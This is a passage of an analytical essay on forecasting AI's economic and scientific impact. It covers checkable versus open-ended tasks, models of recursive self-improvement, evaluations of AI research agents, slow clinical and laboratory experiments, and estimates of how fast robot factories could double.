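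When a model's attempts at a task can be checked, the model can learn from them instead of from human text, and nobody has to demonstrate a solution. Bengio and colleagues report that recent reasoning models learned from millions of chains of reasoning that models had generated. Compute has become a good substitute for data on these tasks, because a developer with more chips can generate and check more attempts.

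This kind of training only works if the check is cheap. If a model makes a million attempts during training, checking them automatically at one cent each costs $10,000. Having an expert spend an hour on each attempt, at $100 an hour, costs $100 million. Slow checks also delay training, because the model can't learn from an attempt until the result is known. The check must be accurate too, because training rewards whatever passes, including wrong answers that look right. Finally, the model must succeed at least occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce.

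Open-ended tasks, such as choosing a research direction or a business strategy, usually fail the first two conditions and often the third. Experts may disagree about whether an attempt was good, and the outcome may take years to appear.

### Narrow and broad capability

If AI improves much faster on checkable tasks, AI research could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the rest of the economy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this by dividing AI's abilities into narrow capability (C₁), which helps find better algorithms, and broad capability (C₂), which produces economic value. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into algorithmic progress.

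The model uses ordinary elasticities, which differ from the elasticity of substitution. Here ε(Y, X) is the percentage change in Y when X rises by 1%. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms and Ȧ the amount by which it improves in a given period. Algorithmic progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it speeds up without more staff or chips, when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

The first term measures how past progress makes further discoveries easier or harder. The product measures the loop in which better algorithms make AI a better researcher, which in turn leads to better algorithms. Broad capability doesn't appear at all. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the paper's condition (3) adds one more term:

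ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A) / d log A > 1

The passthrough, ε(C₂, A), is how much broad capability improves when algorithms improve by 1%. The new term, a "superelasticity", is the percentage by which the passthrough changes when algorithms improve by 1%. It is negative if each further improvement in algorithms helps less on the wider range of tasks than the last.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first term is 0.4 and the loop is 0.8, for a total of 1.2. Each 1% improvement in algorithms then raises their growth rate by about 0.2%. If the superelasticity is −0.3, the same improvement also shrinks the passthrough by 0.3%, so the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 0.1%. The left side of condition (3) is then only 0.9. Broad capability still improves, but more and more slowly, while algorithmic progress accelerates.

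Cunningham and colleagues consider a negative superelasticity plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while a lack of data could limit AI in other practical areas. They also call this clean split between tasks a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and coding, with real but very uneven economic effects. Skills from checkable tasks might also eventually transfer to others. Their rough calibration suggests that the feedback is strengthening but still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

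The split matters for Davidson's forecast because 100%-AI must be able to do every cognitive task. A laboratory could automate most of its algorithm research and still be far from building such a system. The gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI would then be wide, even if laboratories crossed the early part quickly.

### Results on checkable tasks

AI has improved rapidly on tasks with checkable answers. In 2024, researchers released FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, and the best systems solved under 2% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. AI has also produced new mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. AI systems have refuted the Exponential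 Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are for computers.

They also give two examples from software. AI ported the 500,000-line codebase of the programming tool Bun from one language to another in under two weeks. It also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them.

These achievements took more than mechanical search, and some needed ideas that specialists had missed for decades. But in each case a computer could do much of the checking, by verifying a proof, running tests or trying to exploit a flaw.

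### Research papers by AI agents

Open-ended research has gone much less well. The CRUX project tests AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, on work that has no simple score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model credits, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

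The agents' papers received scores of 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' failures were in judgement. They proposed sensible hypotheses, much like the original authors' first ideas, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their model credits.

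The agents also received plenty of criticism and made poor use of it. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction. If AI can judge research better than it can produce it, developers could use its judgements as the reward in reinforcement learning. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

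Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software failed in similar ways, so a software fault is a less likely explanation, but stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If it is mostly a matter of improving measurable scores, the agents' weaknesses matter less for AI R&D than for other fields.

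### Judging ideas before anyone has tried them

A researcher also needs to choose a promising project before seeing any results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using AI safety proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They often disagreed at first, but discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised their estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a large difference in score raised it to 77% and left 92 pairs.

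The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. Almost all the models' scores could plausibly have come from guessing.

With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the benchmark can't rank models reliably. It does show that none of them matched the experts. The comparison was somewhat unfair, since the experts could talk to one another and revise their scores. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The experts' preferences also don't establish which projects would succeed. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think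 future models could close the gap.

A much larger test had similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models identified the topics and methods that human researchers were using, but rarely proposed their specific approaches. Blinded expert reviewers rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected chance of success. Ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which is evidence against the models having found good directions that people had overlooked.

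Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. There is good evidence that the gap exists, but it is less certain that the gap is growing, because there are many measurements of progress on verifiable tasks and very few on open-ended ones.

### The Goodhart singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated AI research inside a data center would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. Models become good at what they practise, Reed argues, and AI companies lack the data to let them practise most jobs. The internet is full of writing about negotiating, managing and designing products, but it contains few step-by-step records of people doing these things and of the results. Coding is an exception because the finished work is itself text.

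An isolated system would therefore have to improve itself against benchmarks, and its scores could rise without much gain in real ability. Reed points out that this already happens in coding, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-Bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess.

AI already generates its own training data for tasks that are easy to check. Bengio and colleagues warn that doing the same for creative writing, strategic planning or scientific hypotheses could cause model collapse, in which errors build up as each generation of models learns from the output of the last. Developers could train a second model to act as the judge, but in February 2026 this was still largely theoretical for tasks that are hard to verify. A model's judgement can also depend heavily on the prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026)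 tests whether models can recognise weak research proposals. The older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B identified only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered weak. With a harsher prompt it identified 55.6%, but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the good ones.

Simulation works when its builder knows the rules, as with games or electronic circuits. Reed argues that it can't work for many economic tasks, because the needed information doesn't exist until people act. No simulator can show which product customers will prefer if they haven't yet seen the choices. This argument is convincing for markets and politics, but many cognitive tasks depend less on strangers' unknown preferences. An accountant or a structural engineer works largely to written standards, and a company could build realistic practice tasks with help from a few experts. Genewein and colleagues think AI may overcome the data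 shortage fairly smoothly by learning from its interactions in simulation and in the real world. Their proposal for real-world learning is close to Reed's own conclusion.

Better algorithms might also need less data, though the historical evidence is mixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of each year's public training recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given performance 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The experiments used very little compute and fairly easy tests, so the ratio may differ for the largest models. If it holds, much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress came from better data, and compute-based forecasts depend on data more than their equations show.

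The best evidence against Reed appeared a few months after his essay, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out by trying things. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra matched and then surpassed people in how few actions it needed. With OpenAI's own software for preserving the model's reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%, according to R&D World, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed.

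A model that can learn a new game this quickly may not need a large training set for every new job. Reed had doubted that researchers inside a data center could develop a good method for learning on the job without varied real problems to test it on. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that they can make at least some progress with artificial problems. But the games respond immediately to every move and make it clear when the player has succeeded, while a new manager gets slow, ambiguous feedback. The result therefore shows that AI can use feedback efficiently, but not that it can learn without feedback.

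The main uncertainty is whether skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other work. Reed sees no convincing evidence that reinforcement learning generalises widely, and his view is supported by the near-chance TASTE scores of models that excel elsewhere. The CRUX agents' competent engineering and sensible first hypotheses suggest partial transfer. If transfer improves with scale, the superelasticity in condition (3) would rise towards zero or above, and a narrow acceleration would become broad. Current evidence doesn't settle the question, but it gives little reason to assume that models skilled at mathematics and code will automatically develop good judgement.

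### How deployment produces data

If AI companies can't generate the missing feedback themselves, they can get it from customers. Better AI attracts more users, their work shows which of the AI's attempts succeeded, and developers use those results to train the next system. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model. If data accumulates in proportion to output, the loop's strength is the effect of capability on output multiplied by the effect of data on capability. For example, if a 1% gain in capability raises output by 0.5%, and 1% more data raises capability by 0.2%, the loop contributes 0.1 towards a threshold of 1. If organizations take years to adopt each new system, capability has little effect on output during that time, and the loop adds almost nothing.

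Slow adoption could therefore slow capability gains as well as their impact. The delay would be uneven, because some kinds of use produce much better data than others. At least 700 million people a week were already using leading AI systems by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, but chat logs seldom show whether the advice worked. A hospital could supply that information by linking an AI system's recommendations to what happened to the patients, but it would first have to adopt the system and agree to share its records. Reed expects organizations with such data to gain bargaining power, and AI companies to enter some industries themselves to get it.

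However, a developer might learn most of what it needs from a few willing hospitals or law firms, even if their competitors wait another decade to adopt its systems. Developers can also hire experts to carry out realistic projects and grade the results, as the market for demonstrations already shows. Slow adoption therefore limits capabilities less than it limits economic impact.

This bottleneck slows progress most where results take a long time to appear. Patient investors can make up for revenue lost to weak adoption, but they can't get the five-year results of a business strategy in its first year. They could pay for many more trials at once, but training would still have to wait for the first outcomes.

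## Experiments that take real time

A scientist may have to wait for a cell to divide, a metal part to crack or a patient to relapse. A manager has to wait for the results of a strategy. Faster thinking doesn't shorten these waits. If AI makes the rest of research quick and cheap, the waits could limit how fast science and medicine advance.

### Why some answers have to be measured

Reasoning, like simulation, can replace an experiment only when people know the rules, and biologists rarely do. Intel's Andy Grove once argued that drug research should learn from the rapid progress of chipmaking. According to LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe replied that people built chips from the ground up, while living things evolved over billions of years and nobody fully understands their rules.

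Even AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on slow experiments. In 2021 it replaced years of laboratory work with a computation, but it had learned from a public archive of protein structures that biologists had measured over decades. The turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy estimates in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) that collecting this data probably took 100,000 PhD-years.

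No comparable archive exists for cancer, a group of more than 200 diseases. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) explains why one would be hard to build. A biopsy shows a tumour at a single moment, and measuring a cell's contents kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cell change. Tumours in a dish are easier to follow, but they lack the organs and blood supply that a real tumour interacts with.

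Even perfect knowledge of the rules may not be enough to predict a chaotic system such as the weather, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days.

### Delays that money can and cannot remove

Research usually proceeds in rounds, with the results of one batch of experiments guiding the next. The total time is roughly

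time = number of rounds × (preparation + running time + analysis)

Suppose a project needs ten rounds of mouse experiments, each with six months of preparation and analysis and six months of waiting for the mice, for a total of ten years. AI that did the preparation and analysis instantly would cut this to five years. Using a hundred times as many mice would not shorten each experiment, but testing more ideas at once might reduce the number of rounds. With five rounds instead of ten, the project would take two and a half years. To go much faster, the researchers would need a quicker experiment.

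Some slow experiments can be replaced with faster ones. Metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, depends mostly on the number of load cycles. A machine that applies 50 cycles a second needs about 230 days to reach a billion, while an ultrasonic machine running at 20,000 a second needs about 14 hours. The faster test can mislead if rust contributes to the cracks, because rust takes days or years to form however fast the machine runs.

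Plant breeders can grow up to six generations of wheat a year under long hours of artificial light. But they have to grow a new variety outdoors to learn how it yields in wet and dry years. Planting it in many regions at once can replace some of those years, but it can't reveal effects on the soil that build up over a decade.

Such shortcuts help least with slow diseases. A drug company can recruit patients faster by paying more hospitals to take part, but it still has to wait five years to learn whether a drug keeps people alive that long. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of a primate's lifespan.

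### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biology researcher, built a forecast around these limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much extra intelligence helps with a task if nothing else changes, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". For example, a laboratory waiting for its mice may gain little from extra intelligence.

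Amodei lists five things that can limit an intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex for anyone to solve, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Most of these limits weaken over time. For example, AI might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow test on animals.

He forecasts that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He reasons that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, that occur about once a year. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few scientists tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about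 CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue many at once.

Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because each experiment takes a minimum amount of time and researchers need a minimum number of rounds of experiments. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because researchers can pursue more lines of work in parallel, even though this doesn't speed up any one series of experiments.

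The CRISPR example is good evidence that biology has been short of insight, but it covers only part of the route to a cure. British regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine in November 2023, 11 years after the paper that introduced the method. The example is also subject to selection bias, because historians remember the neglected ideas that turned out to work, and the ones that scientists were right to neglect are harder to count.

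Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He expects that very effective drugs could take about a year in total, which would leave time for a few attempts within the decade. He makes an exception for ageing, because AI might double the human lifespan within ten years but nobody could confirm it by then.

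### What Amodei has said since

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". He said that someone still has to discover the drug, manufacture it and get it approved, and that even the COVID vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through testing and approval, and warned that a flood of new drugs could overload the system.

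Even so, his public forecast has become bolder. In September he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). Anthropic's model Claude had just discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes, the kind of discovery his essay had described. In November he told prospective investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Constantin, *Can AI cure cancer?*, 2026).

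The date has barely changed since the 2024 essay, whose aggressive scenario had most of these advances arriving in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. But in the essay he expected some rare cancers to persist and doubted that medicine could reverse existing Alzheimer's damage, while his sentence to investors included no exceptions.

### Better drugs and faster trials

Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called the ten-year goal impossible. The genomics researcher Ruxandra Teslo gives a more detailed objection in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed, since a better drug is more likely to pass, but doctors still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. Teslo is responding to a prediction of one-year trials that she attributes to Amodei. In the published interview, Patel,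 not Amodei, supposed that a trial might take a year, but Teslo's objection applies equally to the similar figure in Amodei's essay.

Osteoporosis trials are slow even though researchers can already predict which drugs will work. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that help the rats usually help people. About 84% of Phase III trials, the large final trials before approval, succeed for osteoporosis, compared with 58% across all diseases. The osteoporosis trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers must wait for enough patients to break a bone. Teslo finds only two candidates left in late-stage development. Cheap older drugs also make this market less attractive, so the cost of trials may not fully explain why so few remain.

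Amodei's point about very effective drugs still has force, as a standard formula for survival trials shows. For a trial that splits its patients evenly between drug and placebo, with the usual statistical standards,

deaths needed ≈ 31 / (ln h)²

where *h* is the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on placebo. To detect a drug that cuts the death rate by 20%, researchers must observe about 630 deaths. For a drug that halves it, they need only about 65. The trial can then be much smaller or end much sooner.

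Safety doesn't become easier to prove in the same way. To be 95% confident that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 patients with no cases, however well the drug works. If the harm takes two years to appear, they must follow those patients for that long. COVID was also an unusually favourable case, because so many people were catching the disease that trials recorded enough infections within months. A one-year timetable is therefore most plausible for diseases that progress quickly and for drugs with large benefits, and least plausible for slow chronic disease.

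Teslo also sees a circular problem, because AI needs rich data from human patients to predict which drugs will work, and those data come from trials that run at today's pace. She would therefore expand small early trials, which mainly test how a drug behaves in people. Other biologists object to the timetable more than to the goal. Eric Kelsic, head of the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI alone won't cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people do it.

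### How much faster could drugs arrive?

The trade association BIO and its partners tracked drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found these averages:

| Stage | Purpose | Average length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Check safety and dose in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Look for a first sign of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Confirm the benefit in a large group | 3.3 years | 58% |
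| Regulatory review | Decide on approval | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All stages | | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

Before Phase I, researchers search for a biological target and a molecule that acts on it, then test the molecule on animals. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that the search takes about 4.5 years and the animal tests take another year. A successful drug therefore takes about 16 years in all.

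| Scenario | Years from start to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 16 | 1 |
| Discovery becomes instant | 11.5 | 1.4 times |
| Trials and review take half as long, discovery unchanged | 10.75 | 1.5 times |
| Instant discovery, and trials and review take half as long | 6.25 | 2.6 times |
| Instant discovery, and trials and review take one year | 2 | 8 times |

The 1.4-fold gain from instant discovery follows from Amdahl's law, because discovery takes up only 28% of the original time. Using Amodei's figure of seven to eight years for trials and approval raises the gain only to about 1.5-fold. Halving the length of the trials would save slightly more time than eliminating discovery.

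A lower failure rate would let more drugs succeed, but it would not change any of these rows, because each successful drug still has to pass through every stage. If AI doubled the success rate in Phase II, about 16 of every 100 candidates would reach approval instead of 8. A company that tested one candidate at a time would wait an average of 34 years for an approval, down from 61.

Companies can avoid most of that wait by testing many candidates at once. At today's success rates, 28 independent candidates give a 90% chance of at least one approval in a single pass of ten and a half years. With the better Phase II rate, 14 would be enough. Money and better predictions can therefore substitute for each other, but neither shortens the pass. Candidates are also rarely independent. Many Alzheimer's drugs were based on the same theory of the disease and failed together. When each attempt must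 build on the lessons of the last, avoiding one failure can save most of a decade.

### The case of rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Insilico begins the project |
| February 2021 | It selects the molecule, about 18 months after finding the target |
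| November 2021 | First healthy volunteer receives the drug |
| April 2023 | Phase IIa trial begins in China |
| June 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the Phase IIa results |
| September 2026 | First patient in Phase III receives the drug |
| 2029 to 2030 | Possible approval, by the lead investigator's estimate |

Discovery took about a third of the usual time. If the drug wins approval on schedule, the whole process will have taken 10 or 11 years instead of 16, a speed-up of about 1.5. That is close to the table's estimate for instant discovery with trials of ordinary length. This is only one drug, though, and the last few years of its timeline are a forecast.

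The drug could also fail. The Phase IIa trial had 71 patients at 22 sites, according to MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 less. This is encouraging, but the groups were small and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the benefit lasts. The larger Phase III trial, which Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July, will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots's *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*.

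Treatment accounts for little of the timeline. Phase IIa took more than two years from launch to publication, although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. Phase III requires one year of treatment, but approval is three to four years away. Recruiting patients, raising money, analysing results and waiting for regulators fill most of the rest, and more hospitals, more funding or better administration could shorten much of that. Kapoor and colleagues argue that analysts should start from the fact that trials are slow, then ask how to make drug testing faster. Rentosertib's dates suggest that testing could become considerably faster before biology sets the limit.

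### What automated laboratories have achieved

In automated laboratories, AI chooses the experiments and robots carry out much of the work. Ju Li's group at MIT described one such system, CRESt, in September 2025. Over three months it explored more than 900 chemical compositions for fuel-cell catalysts and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. Its best catalyst delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

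In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments to make protein more cheaply outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of the protein fell to 40% below the previous best.

Automation can also collect more data while an experiment runs. Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University built a laboratory that makes quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light. Earlier systems let each reaction finish before measuring it. In 2025 the group instead varied the ingredients continuously and measured the mixture every half second as it flowed past a sensor, which produced at least ten times as much data.

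These projects are good evidence that AI can run large numbers of short experiments and learn from them. Ginkgo's robots tested about 6,000 mixtures per round, but the rounds had to run one after another. Six rounds fit into a few months when a reaction takes hours. If each round required a year of treatment, six rounds would take at least six years.

Many laboratories still depend on manual work, and AI advice may not make up for a lack of practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only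 group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Ways around the wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts that drug trials and other sequential experiments will slow progress. It still considers a century of technological progress in a decade more likely than not once AI matches human researchers, partly because AI could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to choosing the most useful experiments. Good choices can greatly reduce the number of rounds of experiments. To find the one faulty part among 1,000, a technician who checks them one by one needs about 500 tests on average, while one who can test half of the remaining parts at a time needs only ten. Extra intelligence can't reduce the number of yes-or-no tests any further.

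AI researchers could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Amodei suggests, for instance, simulating how a drug moves through the body, or using records of past patients instead of a new placebo group. The records would let a trial recruit fewer people, but doctors would still have to follow the treated patients for just as long. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) distinguishes a model's prediction from evidence that a drug will help patients. Simulations are most reliable where researchers have already compared many predictions with real outcomes, so they will probably replace routine safety tests before they replace the first trial of a new kind of treatment.

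Surrogate endpoints can shorten a trial's minimum duration. They are early signs, such as a change in the blood, that stand in for slower outcomes such as survival. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found regulators relied on surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%, so faster endpoints can bring more drugs into testing as well as speed up each trial.

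A bad surrogate can be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to save lives. In a large American trial, some of these drugs increased deaths. Researchers therefore have to run long trials at least once to validate a surrogate against the real outcome. Where those trials already exist, AI could analyse them quickly. The effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures still took 12 years, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process more than any gap in the science. For ageing, researchers have yet to collect much of the necessary long-term data.

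Running many trials at once is the simplest response to slow experiments, but it requires money and patients. According to OpenAI, the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years. Ben Liu, who runs a drug company, recalls in Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* that a large pharmaceutical firm turned down a promising candidate because it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. If AI multiplies the number of candidates without making trials cheaper, many will have to wait to be tested.

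MacAskill and Moorhouse try to estimate the combined effect of these limits. They assume that thinking accounts for 70% of research input and physical work and equipment for 30%. If physical inputs never grow, they calculate, a tenfold acceleration needs only 3.7 times as much additional thinking as it otherwise would, and AI could supply far more than that. But their formula sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical inputs at 1, so enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the same shares, even unlimited thinking would raise effective research input at most 3.3-fold and the initial pace of progress about 2.5-fold. In a footnote, they test a model in which additional researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do until experiments finish, and concede that the case for a tenfold acceleration is then unclear.

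Their forecast is also for average progress across all fields, and progress could be very uneven. Duraisamy guesses that AI could address about 90% of what slows down pure mathematics but only 30% of what slows down commercial aviation, where companies must build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and replace expensive fleets. By Amdahl's law, mathematics could then advance up to ten times as fast, but aviation only up to about 1.4 times as fast. Rapid gains in mathematics and software could produce a century of average progress in a decade while many of the first AI-designed drugs were still in trials.

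## Robots, factories and other physical capacity

After the experiments are finished, someone still has to build the result. An AI that can do every cognitive task could design a turbine and plan every step of its assembly, but making the turbine also takes metal, a site, and people or machines to cut and join the parts.

Once a developer has trained a capable AI system, it can run millions of copies on chips it already owns, but each new crane takes materials and factory time. The factory needs machine tools, which other factories have to make. The machines that already exist therefore limit how many new ones the economy can add in a year.

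Growth could still become very fast if machines did all the work of making machines. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought, Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this feedback loop an industrial explosion. They describe three stages: human labour directed by AI, robot factories that reproduce themselves, and nanotechnology. They expect the industrial explosion to start later than the acceleration in AI research and to run more slowly at first. They estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms, and that a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

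### Human labour directed by AI

Before capable robots exist, AI can increase physical output by directing human workers. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can watch and advise them as they work. AI could also coordinate thousands of people on one project. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
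|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | about 2 | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move into physical work |

The factors multiply to 12, which they round to ten. The gap between firms is the least reliable factor, because some of it comes from better equipment, which advice can't supply. The calculation also assumes that extra labour always has enough machines to work with. If labour and equipment matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the first and last factors together quadruple effective labour but raise output only 1.6-fold. If better management then tripled output, the total gain would be about fivefold.

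Even a fivefold gain would transform the economy, but it could happen only once, because people would then be working about as efficiently as they can. Further growth would have to come from robots.

### Robot factories that reproduce themselves

Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories that make parts for machines, which make parts for other machines. The network as a whole could reproduce everything in it, so no single robot would have to build a copy of itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid because today's equipment suits human bodies, but later robots could take other forms.

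Growth in physical capacity can be measured by its doubling time, which is how long the number of robots and similar machines takes to double. The last doubling of the world's robots took about six years. One estimate of how fast doubling could become assumes today's physical technology, with abundant AI labour to run it.

One method is to compare the value factories add with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add about $2.6 trillion of value.

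doubling time ≈ value of capital / value added per year = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

If factories put new equipment to work as soon as they made it, compounding would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for several things the ratio ignores. Large factories often take more than a year to build. Labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital, but automated factories could run day and night, which they think more than compensates. Superhuman management might also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

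The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the factory already exists. Firms usually spread the cost of a factory over about ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double in one year, that year's robots would have to cover ten times as much of the cost. This raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers lower it to about one.

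Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the payback method, and another reason to do so is that it values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. The factory method's $5.4 trillion leaves out the capital of the mines, power stations and builders that manufacturers depend on. Much of what manufacturers make, such as food and medicine, also can't be used to build anything. The appendix closes with a looser estimate of "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years while demand was strong, so a doubling time of one to two years has precedents for single products, though not for a whole industrial base.

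### Why the doubling time could shorten

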